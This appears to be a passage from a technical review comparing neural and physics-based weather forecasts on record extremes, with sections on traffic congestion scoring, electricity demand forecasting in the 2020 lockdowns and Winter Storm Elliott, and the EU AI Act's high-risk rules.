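Van Velthoven and colleagues tested whether neural forecasters keep their advantage when the weather breaks a record by a wide margin. They compared four neural ensembles (WeatherNext 2, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast) with the physics-based one. The forecasts covered land in 2022, two to ten days ahead, on a 1.5-degree grid, and the records came from ERA5 data for 1979–2021. To make margins comparable between places, they divided each margin by the year-to-year standard deviation of the month's highest (or lowest) value. If the record is 40 °C and that standard deviation is 1.5 °C, a threshold two standard deviations beyond the record is 43 °C.

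The table shows the range of the four neural ensembles' improvements in threshold-weighted CRPS, measured against ERA5.

| | At the old record | Two standard deviations beyond |
|---|---|---|
| Heat, 2 days ahead | 18–34% | 55–62% |
| Heat, 10 days ahead | 2–10% | 26–46% |
| Cold, 2 days ahead | 34–41% | 20–42% |

Wind records were harder for the neural models. Two days ahead, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 improved on the physics-based ensemble by 16–19% at the old record, but GenCast-mini was 29% worse. For deep wind records ten days ahead, only ArchesWeatherGen was still better than the ensemble, while U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were about 5% worse.

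Most of WeatherNext 2's growing advantage for heat comes from days without such extremes, so it is not strong evidence of extrapolation. The physics-based ensemble's forecast probabilities implied 8.3 times as many of the deepest heat records as ERA5 contained, and these many false alarms worsened its score. On the deep heat records that did occur, WeatherNext 2's ordinary CRPS was 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble's, although its threshold-weighted score over all cases was 61% better. There were only 28 such records, counted by cell and time, and some may belong to the same heatwave. The result is therefore good evidence that neural ensembles seldom give false warnings of extraordinary heat, but it tells us almost nothing about how well they predict that heat when it occurs.

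The evidence is better for cold. When extreme cold occurred, WeatherNext 2 was more accurate than the physics-based ensemble. Its average threshold-weighted CRPS over the 203 cases at the coldest threshold was 0.38 °C, against 0.74 °C for the ensemble.

Van Velthoven and colleagues found that the physics-based ensemble predicted far too many deep heat records, while Wessel and colleagues found that it predicted too few records. The two teams used different thresholds and, probably more importantly, different datasets as ground truth.

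### The choice of reference data can reverse the ranking

ERA5 and the operational analysis are both estimates of the weather, and they often disagree about records. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 were in both. The operational analysis has finer detail over mountains and coasts, and it is cooler than ERA5 over much of the tropics. Both teams defined past records from ERA5, so a steady half-degree difference between the datasets can create or erase a record.

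Van Velthoven and colleagues measured the effect on single-value forecasts for 2020, including two-day forecasts from HRES, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. The table gives the RMSE on records identified in ERA5, and only the dataset used to calculate the errors changes.

| | Heat, ERA5 (°C) | Heat, operational analysis (°C) | Wind, ERA5 (m/s) | Wind, operational analysis (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
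| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

For record heat, HRES ranked worst when scored against one reference dataset and best against the other. Across all temperatures, not just records, every forecaster had smaller errors against the dataset it was trained on or started from. The ranking reversed in the same way for record cold, but for record wind HRES had the smallest errors against both datasets.

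In their main test, Zhang and colleagues scored the neural forecasters against ERA5 and HRES against the operational analysis. This common practice avoids penalising a forecaster for small differences between the datasets. On the coarser grid in the table, it would give errors of 0.87 °C for HRES and 1.42 °C for GraphCast. But the events were selected from ERA5, so errors in ERA5 helped make some of them look extreme. Zhang and colleagues noticed that the operational analysis tended to show the same events as slightly milder, which gave HRES an easier target. When records are identified separately in each dataset, the errors are 1.16 °C for HRES and 1.42 °C for GraphCast, which halves the gap. They also scored HRES and operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against the operational analysis alone, and HRES was still more accurate.

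The probabilistic results also depend on which dataset is treated as the truth. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5, most of the operational neural forecasters' advantage disappeared, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for heat records three days ahead. An older version of GenCast, trained only on ERA5, clearly beat the physics-based ensemble when scored against ERA5 but did worst when scored against the operational analysis.

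Weather stations offer a more independent check, since neither neural forecaster trained on them directly, although both datasets draw on station measurements. At 5,778 stations, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for heat records by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours, and WeatherGen improved it by 7% and 16%. This is probably the best evidence that the neural ensembles are better at forecasting record heat. Records are still hard to forecast, since 50–52% of station records were hotter than every neural ensemble member, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble.

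### What survives of the first study

The warning about single-value forecasts still holds. In 2020, ERA5 contained 1,084 cold records and 2,676 wind records on the coarser grid used by Van Velthoven and colleagues. FuXi forecast only 19 cold records and 38 wind records ten days ahead. Such low counts may be reasonable for an average of possible futures, but someone who reads the forecast as the likely weather will conclude that records almost never happen.

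The forecasts can still contain a useful warning. If 41 °C followed one in five forecasts of 38 °C at a given place, a forecast of 38 °C there should raise concern about a 40 °C record. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) used the outcomes that followed similar forecasts at the same place to turn each single-value forecast into a probability distribution, requiring only that a higher forecast never give a lower distribution. It then scored the distributions with the threshold-weighted CRPS. By this score, GraphCast beat HRES on records set in 2020 for every variable, type of record and lead time.

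This method measures how much information a forecast contains, even if its raw values are too mild. But Biegert and colleagues fitted the distributions to the same year they used for scoring, so the results show what a forecaster could achieve with an ideal correction. To check this, they took Pangu-Weather and HRES, fitted the correction to 2018 and 2019, and applied it to 2020. The ranking mostly held for the hottest and coldest 1% of temperatures, though the loss from using past data generally grew at more extreme thresholds.

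In a parallel test on 2022, HRES and three neural forecasters had the same starting data and the same reference. HRES looked better when cases were selected by observed records. After the correction, it was best only at short lead times. The neural forecasters mostly missed records, while HRES mostly gave false alarms.

The replies don't fully explain HRES's low errors on record days, however. Wessel and colleagues attribute them to HRES being a single simulation, which isn't pulled towards the mean. But a simulation drawn at random from a correct forecast would do no better than the mean forecast. In the example with a mean of 41 °C, random simulations also have a mean of 41 °C on the days that end up above 43 °C, so they fall short by the same 2.4 °C on average. Their scatter raises their RMSE to 2.6 °C, compared with 2.4 °C for the mean forecast.

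HRES must therefore have had some other advantage. Wessel and colleagues found that its forecast was warmer than the ensemble mean for more than 80% of heat records, whereas a random member would be warmer about half the time. HRES may be warmer than the ensemble in general, or it may benefit from being scored against an analysis from its own system. It may also have had better information, which would be consistent with its lead at short range in the 2022 test by Biegert and colleagues.

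HRES has its strongest remaining advantage in predicting wind records, but whether it is the better choice also depends on the cost of false alarms. Measured against ERA5, HRES predicted 43% of wind records two days ahead, and 25% of its record forecasts were right. GraphCast predicted 22% of them, but 62% of its record forecasts were right. A harbour operator who can secure cranes cheaply would prefer HRES, but one who loses a day's trade with every warning might prefer GraphCast.

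The replies provide less evidence about extrapolation. Both cover only 2022, and Wessel and colleagues studied only temperature, which varies smoothly and is easier to forecast than many other extremes. A local record may not be new to a forecaster trained on the whole world, as the Dubai rainfall showed. Some of the records in Wessel and colleagues' study may not have been new locally either. They defined records by the years up to 2017, but according to Van Velthoven and colleagues, the version of WeatherNext 2 used for the 2022 forecasts was trained on data up to 2021. A place could have passed its old record in 2019 and again, by a smaller margin, in 2022, so the training data would already have included a more extreme value. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided this problem by defining records by the years up to 2021.

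Removing events from training, as in the cyclone experiment, is still the most direct way to test extrapolation. Wessel and colleagues recommend such experiments and accept that their own results don't rule out limits on how well neural models extrapolate. Their results do show that any such limits didn't make the neural ensembles worse than the physics-based one at forecasting the record heat of 2022.

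Zhang and colleagues do not appear to have answered the October papers. They argued in their article that probabilistic neural forecasters would probably have similar trouble, because they also learn from ERA5. Sebastian Engelke, one of its authors, was more optimistic in Tandon (2026), *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, saying that such forecasters are more likely to capture records because they produce several possible futures. In slides dated 7 May 2026, Zhang and colleagues wrote that their own evaluation of probabilistic forecasts was under way. Erich Fischer, another author, told Tandon that the study was a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly. The October results weaken that warning for heat, but two papers about one year are weak grounds for switching off physics-based models. The neural forecasters tested in 2022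 also started from ECMWF's physics-based analysis.

### Scoring a traffic forecaster on congestion

The same rules apply to motorway traffic. An analyst should define congestion in advance, for example as any speed below 40 km/h, and score every period in the test data, including those with free-flowing traffic. The Brier score measures how well the forecaster predicts whether a jam will occur. The threshold-weighted CRPS, added up over speeds below 40 km/h, also measures how well it predicts the jam's severity.

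Suppose the current readings lead to a jam 10% of the time. An honest forecaster gives a 10% chance, and an alarmist gives 50%. Judged only on the cases where a jam occurred, the alarmist has the better Brier score (0.25 against 0.81, where lower is better). Over all cases, the honest forecaster scores 0.09 and the alarmist 0.25. The congestion errors that Xie and Mallick reported have the same bias in favor of forecasters that exaggerate the risk.

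Scoring the morning peak or the hour after a reported crash separately causes no such bias, because the time and the crash report are available when the forecast is issued. The analyst can then check tail calibration within each group. If the forecast probabilities of a jam during the morning peak add up to 30 but 45 jams occur, the forecasts understate the risk, even if the 90% intervals have the right coverage over the whole year.

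All the forecasters should be scored against the same detector data. Speeds from road sensors and speeds from vehicles' location signals could differ on which slow periods count as jams, much as the two weather datasets differ on which events are records. To judge whether a difference between forecasters is more than luck, the analyst should resample whole days instead of single readings, because errors close together in time are related. Wessel and colleagues resampled five-day blocks because errors on neighbouring days are also related.

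## Electricity demand in lockdowns and winter storms

Demand forecasters learn from past days how much electricity people use. Even with a perfect weather forecast, they can fail when people change their habits, as in the 2020 lockdowns, or when severe cold arrives at an unusual time, as in Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022. These errors are costly because grid operators can store little electricity and must schedule power stations hours or days ahead.

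### France in spring 2020

In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) measured how much forecasts worsened. Their basic forecaster was a generalised additive model (GAM), the main type the French supplier EDF uses, rather than a neural network. It adds up separate curves for influences such as temperature and time of year, and also uses demand from one day and one week earlier. They trained it on half-hourly data from 2012 to August 2019.

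The model's MAPE was 1.39% from September 2019 to mid-March 2020, 4.83% in the first month of lockdown and 3.12% from mid-April to early June. Part of the rise came from lower demand, which makes the same error a larger percentage, but the RMSE also rose from 1,085 to 2,961 MW in the first month. The forecasts were too high, and experts had to correct them. The study used observed temperatures instead of forecast ones, so errors in live use would probably have been larger in all three periods.

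### How online updating works

Online updating adjusts a trained forecaster as each new outcome arrives. Obst and colleagues kept the model's curves fixed and re-estimated each curve's weight. One version uses a forgetting factor, so an error from *k* steps ago counts e^(−*μk*) times as much as a current one.

A simplified version with a single correction shows how this works. Each day, the analyst divides actual demand by the original forecast and updates

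new correction = *λ* × old correction + (1 − *λ*) × latest ratio,

where *λ* = e^(−*μ*). The next forecast is the original one multiplied by the new correction. Suppose a lockdown cuts demand by 10% of the original forecast. With *λ* = 0.9, the correction falls from 1 to 0.99 after one day and 0.981 after two. After *n* days, 10*λ*ⁿ percentage points of the error remain.

| *λ* | Error left after 2 days (points) | Error left after 7 days (points) | Days until at most 1 point remains | Noise added in ordinary times (points) |
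|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 9.6 | 8.7 | 114 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 8.1 | 4.8 | 22 | 0.34 |
| 0.7 | 4.9 | 0.8 | 7 | 0.63 |

The last column is based on daily demand varying randomly by 1.5%. Fast forgetting makes the correction follow this noise. Obst and colleagues set *μ* using the last year of training data, which contained no lockdown, so their choice suited ordinary times.

A Kalman filter can change its speed. It keeps a variance *P* for its uncertainty about the correction and compares it with the variance of daily noise, σ²:

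*K* = *P* / (*P* + σ²)

new correction = old correction + *K* × (latest ratio − old correction)

new *P* = (1 − *K*)*P* + *Q*,

where *Q* is how much the true correction may drift in a day. With σ² = 2.25 and *P* = 0.25, in squared percentage points, *K* is 0.1 and the filter starts out as slow as the version with *λ* = 0.9. But an analyst can tell it that a lockdown has begun by adding, say, 100 to *P*. *K* then jumps to 0.98, and the first day's data remove all but about 0.2 points of the error, apart from that day's noise. *K* falls to about 0.5 on the second day and 0.34 on the third, so the filter roughly averages the days since the break.

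The table shows the MAPE of the main methods in France.

| | First month | Mid-April to early June |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Forgetting factor | 3.94% | 1.97% |
| Kalman filter | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Kalman filter, told of the break | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.78% | 1.80% |
| Adjustment from Italy | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Adjustment from Italy, then fine-tuning | 2.81% | 1.72% |

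Giving the filter information about the break cut the first month's error by a quarter. This information came from people, who knew the date of the lockdown before its effects could appear in demand data. The error was still about twice the filter's pre-lockdown 1.26%, because the real filter had to learn ten coefficients and behaviour kept changing during the month.

### Fine-tuning and borrowing from Italy

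Fine-tuning starts from the old model's coefficients and takes a limited number of small steps towards those that best fit the new data. Obst and colleagues used 50 to 100 steps each time. Stopping early preserves what the model learned before, because a few weeks of data contain little information about most coefficients. Suppose each step closes 40% of the remaining gap to the best-fitting value for a coefficient that the new data determine well, and 0.4% for one that they barely affect. After 50 steps, the first gap has practically disappeared and 82% of the second remains.

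In France, only the coefficients for earlier demand changed noticeably. Before lockdown, the model had learned that demand is much higher on Monday than on Sunday. In lockdown every day resembled a Saturday, so the Monday coefficient fell. Fine-tuning was almost as accurate as the Kalman filter with the break built in, but neither could adapt much on the first day, when there were no lockdown data.

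Italy had locked down a week before France, so the researchers fine-tuned an Italian model, measured how its coefficients changed, scaled the changes to French demand and added them to the French model. On the first two days, this gave an RMSE of 1,984 MW, against 2,674 MW for the Kalman filter with the break and 3,005 MW for the original model. Italian demand later recovered faster than French demand, and the adjustment then made the forecasts less accurate than they would have been without it.

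Another shortcut was to forecast every day as if it were a Saturday. On its own, this method had a first-month error of 6.09%, worse than the original model's. But it forecast too little demand while the other methods forecast too much, so adding it to a weighted mixture cut the mixture's error from 3.01% to 2.54%.

Obst and colleagues tested no neural networks, but they cite one that Chen, Yang and Zhang trained jointly on several areas with data on people's movements. They write that joint training helped compensate for the shortage of lockdown data.

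### A small neural network ten months later

In *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition*, De Vilmarest and Goude (2021) applied the same approach to a neural network. Entrants forecast hourly demand 16 to 40 hours ahead for an undisclosed place where demand averaged 1.1 GW. The test ran from 18 January to 16 February 2021, so forecasters had about ten months of pandemic data.

The network had two hidden layers of 15 and 10 units. The researchers trained it on data up to the end of 2019, then froze everything except the final layer, which a Kalman filter updated. They also corrected each forecast using errors from the latest 24 hours available. For the frozen network, this correction alone cut the MAE by 57%, from about 39 to 16.7 MW. All MAEs in the table are in MW and include the correction.

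| | Linear regression | GAM | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updating | 22.8 | 22.7 | 16.7 |
| Kalman filter | 14.9 | 15.3 | 13.0 |
| Kalman filter, told of the break | 13.6 | 14.3 | 12.3 |
| Faster Kalman filter | 11.2 | 12.4 | 12.4 |
| One restart in March 2020, then no drift | 14.4 | 28.4 | 35.4 |

Updating cut the network's error by about a quarter, but the best linear regression was more accurate. The method in the last row assumes that behaviour changed once and then stayed the same. It more than doubled the network's error, although it had worked well in France over 12 weeks. The assumption was probably wrong over ten months of changing restrictions.

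With the same correction but no updating, the network's MAE was 20.6 MW in January and February 2020, before the break, so the 2021 test month was probably easier to forecast. The results therefore do not show that the network fully recovered from the pandemic. Results from a network this small are also weak evidence of how a large one would behave.

The winning entry combined many forecasters and had an MAE of 10.84 MW, about 1% of average demand. The team kept changing its method by hand during the month, often because one forecaster had done well in the past week. De Vilmarest and Goude calculate that keeping the first version would have given an MAE of 10.51 MW. Human judgement had helped in France by supplying the lockdown date, but here the team was mostly reacting to a few days of scores.

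### Winter Storm Elliott

Winter Storm Elliott reached the central United States on 21 December 2022 and covered most of the east on 23 and 24 December. Sotkiewicz (2023), in *Winter Storm Elliot PJM Performance*, lists the successive forecasts made by PJM, which runs the largest US grid.

| Peak | Forecast about a day ahead | Last forecast listed | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December, 18:00 | 125.8 GW (−7.6%) | 130.4 GW (−4.3%) | 136.2 GW |
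| 24 December, 8:00 | 119.7 GW (−8.6%) | 129.2 GW (−1.4%) | 131.0 GW |

The demand figures include 1.5 and 2.5 GW that customers would have used if PJM had not called on them to cut back. The day-ahead error for 23 December was 6.6% against metered demand. PJM's usual errors are much smaller; for example, its error for hourly peaks in November 2025 was 1.17%, according to RTO Insider's *load forecast error*.

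Sotkiewicz does not say what kind of model made the forecasts or how much staff adjusted them, so these errors are not evidence against neural networks. He blames the errors on a failure to compare the weather with past cold days. On 30 January 2014, for example, similar temperatures had led to demand of 136.4 GW, almost the same as the peak on 23 December, which was not among PJM's ten highest winter peaks.

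In PJM's account, reported in Energy Connects' *Biggest US Grid Had 23% Power-Plant Failure in December Storm*, temperatures fell by 29°F (16°C) in 12 hours, the steepest drop in a decade. The cold coincided with a holiday weekend, and PJM's review found that the combination produced unprecedented demand for December, according to the American Public Power Association's summary.

Both accounts can be right. The record contained severe cold and Christmas holidays, but apparently nothing quite like this combination. The 2014 comparison was therefore useful, just as storms elsewhere were useful for forecasting Dubai's rainfall. But the right comparison day is easier to choose afterwards. A fair test would fix a rule for selecting similar days, apply it to many past cold spells, and count its false alarms.

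### Demand errors and power-station failures

Generator failures contributed more to the emergency than unexpected demand did. *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023), by the US energy regulator FERC and NERC, the body responsible for grid reliability standards, found that 1,702 generating units in the eastern grid failed, failed to start or lost output. These unplanned losses peaked at 90.5 GW. At that point, including plants already out of service, 18% of expected capacity was unavailable. According to FERC, nearly 80% of the units failed at temperatures above their documented operating minimum.

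PJM avoided cutting off customers, but several utilities in the southeast cut more than 5.4 GW of demand in total, the largest controlled cut in the eastern grid's history. One of them, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), planned for capacity 25% above peak winter demand, according to *Winter storm* (2023). A margin that large could absorb an 8% error in the demand forecast if the power stations were running, but a planning margin counts stations that may be frozen, short of fuel or switched off.

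The demand error still mattered, because it affected which stations PJM started and when. According to Sotkiewicz, PJM ordered no extra units on 22 December for the following day. He lists about 1.6 GW of extra units on 23 December to meet demand and 3.1 GW to relieve transmission bottlenecks, compared with a day-ahead demand error of 10.4 GW. On the morning of 23 December, suppliers traded gas for 24–27 December, while PJM's forecast for the next morning was still more than 8% too low. A station that PJM called later would have had to find gas over a holiday weekend.

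PJM's demand-response reserve was also smaller than expected. Companies that pay customers to use less electricity had told PJM they could cut demand by 4.3 GW on 23 December and 7.4 GW on 24 December, but they delivered only 1.1 GW and 2.4 GW, according to Utility Dive.

Operators should account for the correlation between errors in forecast demand and forecast generation losses when they size reserves. Suppose the demand error has a standard deviation of 3 GW and the generation-loss error has one of 4 GW. The combined standard deviation is 5 GW if the errors are independent, but 6.6 GW if the same cold drives both and their correlation is 0.8.

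Winter Storm Uri, in February 2021, was worse. Texas cut off more than 20 GW of demand, and over 4.5 million people lost power. An earlier official inquiry attributed the generator outages to units unprepared for cold and to problems with gas supply. Meters record only the electricity people receive, so a network trained on the raw record could learn that demand falls in the most extreme cold. Analysts would need to add back the missing demand, as PJM does for customers who cut back on request, but for a long blackout they can only estimate it.

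### Why a two-day storm is different

Online updating helps only if new conditions last long enough for the model to learn from them and then use what it learned. An eight-week lockdown is long enough, but in a two-day storm the data may arrive too late. Entrants in the 2021 competition had to forecast each day using data up to 8:00 the day before. A model for 18:00 that learned only from earlier readings at that hour would therefore forecast both evenings of the storm without data from either. The correction based on recent hours is useful because it can draw on errors from the storm's first morning, which might help a little.

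Updating can also cause errors after the storm. Suppose demand is 8% above the uncorrected forecast for two days and then returns to normal. With *λ* = 0.7 and no delay in the data, the updated forecast is still 5.6% too low on the second day and about 4% too high on the first normal day. Adaptive conformal intervals also lag behind such changes.

PJM responded to the storm by raising its forecast of the next morning's peak from 120.2 GW at 17:45 on 23 December to 126.2 GW six hours later. It then had about eight hours to find generation before the peak.

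Pretrained time-series models are another option because they can use recent readings without retraining. However, in the traffic tests of three such models, the prediction intervals failed most often during transitions. Much of a two-day storm is a transition, so these models may also be unreliable in storms. A model that receives only past demand also has no information about an approaching cold front. A useful test on electricity demand would give the model the weather forecast, hold out whole storms, and report errors at the storms' peaks.

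Until a forecaster has passed such a test, operators need larger reserves before a storm and staff who can judge how unusual it is. If a gigawatt of shortage costs 19 times as much as an idle gigawatt, an operator should prepare for the 95th percentile of demand. With a forecast of 126 GW and a typical error of 2%, the 95th percentile is about 130 GW. If staff judge that the storm raises the typical error to 5%, it rises to about 136 GW. The 5% is hypothetical, but the example shows that staff can prepare for a peak like Elliott's without predicting it exactly.

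Average error is a poor guide to this kind of preparation. One expert, Silverstein, told S&P Global that "what matters is not the mean but the misses". The direction of a miss also matters, because forecasting too much demand usually wastes money on idle power stations, while forecasting too little can contribute to blackouts. PJM forecast too much demand during a late-January storm in 2026, when it had some of its highest peaks ever, according to RTO Insider.

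After Elliott, PJM and its stakeholders adopted 30 recommendations for operations, markets and planning (PJM, *Winter Storm Elliott Recommendations*, 2024). The federal inquiry team listed load forecasting among the preparations that successive reviews had found inadequate, along with winter-proofing power stations and coordinating with gas suppliers.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying electricity. Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. Developers must also look for gaps in the data and account for the setting where the system will be used. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, and allows backup plans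 as one way to achieve robustness. If a system keeps learning in use, as with online updating, its developers must limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs affect later inputs.

The Act sets no minimum number of storms or traffic jams. Ten ordinary years of data may reflect how often severe cold occurs but contain too few examples for a model to learn from. A sensible reading is that the Act requires enough data, or other evidence, for the rare conditions in which people will rely on the system. Technical standards could make this requirement more precise, but they are late.

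These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

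Many forecasters may never have to comply with the rules for high-risk AI. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples, classes AI that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, but not AI that only analyses traffic flow. It also excludes AI that forecasts energy demand, because separate systems handle the grid's core safety functions. It excludes AI that forecasts grid imbalances as well. According to the page, a malfunction in such AI could affect grid stability but has no direct link to harm.

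That exclusion is open to challenge. Under the 2026 regulation, a system counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, even if its purpose is only to improve performance. A lawyer could argue that a demand forecast meets this test when an operator relies on it to decide which power stations to start before a storm. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.
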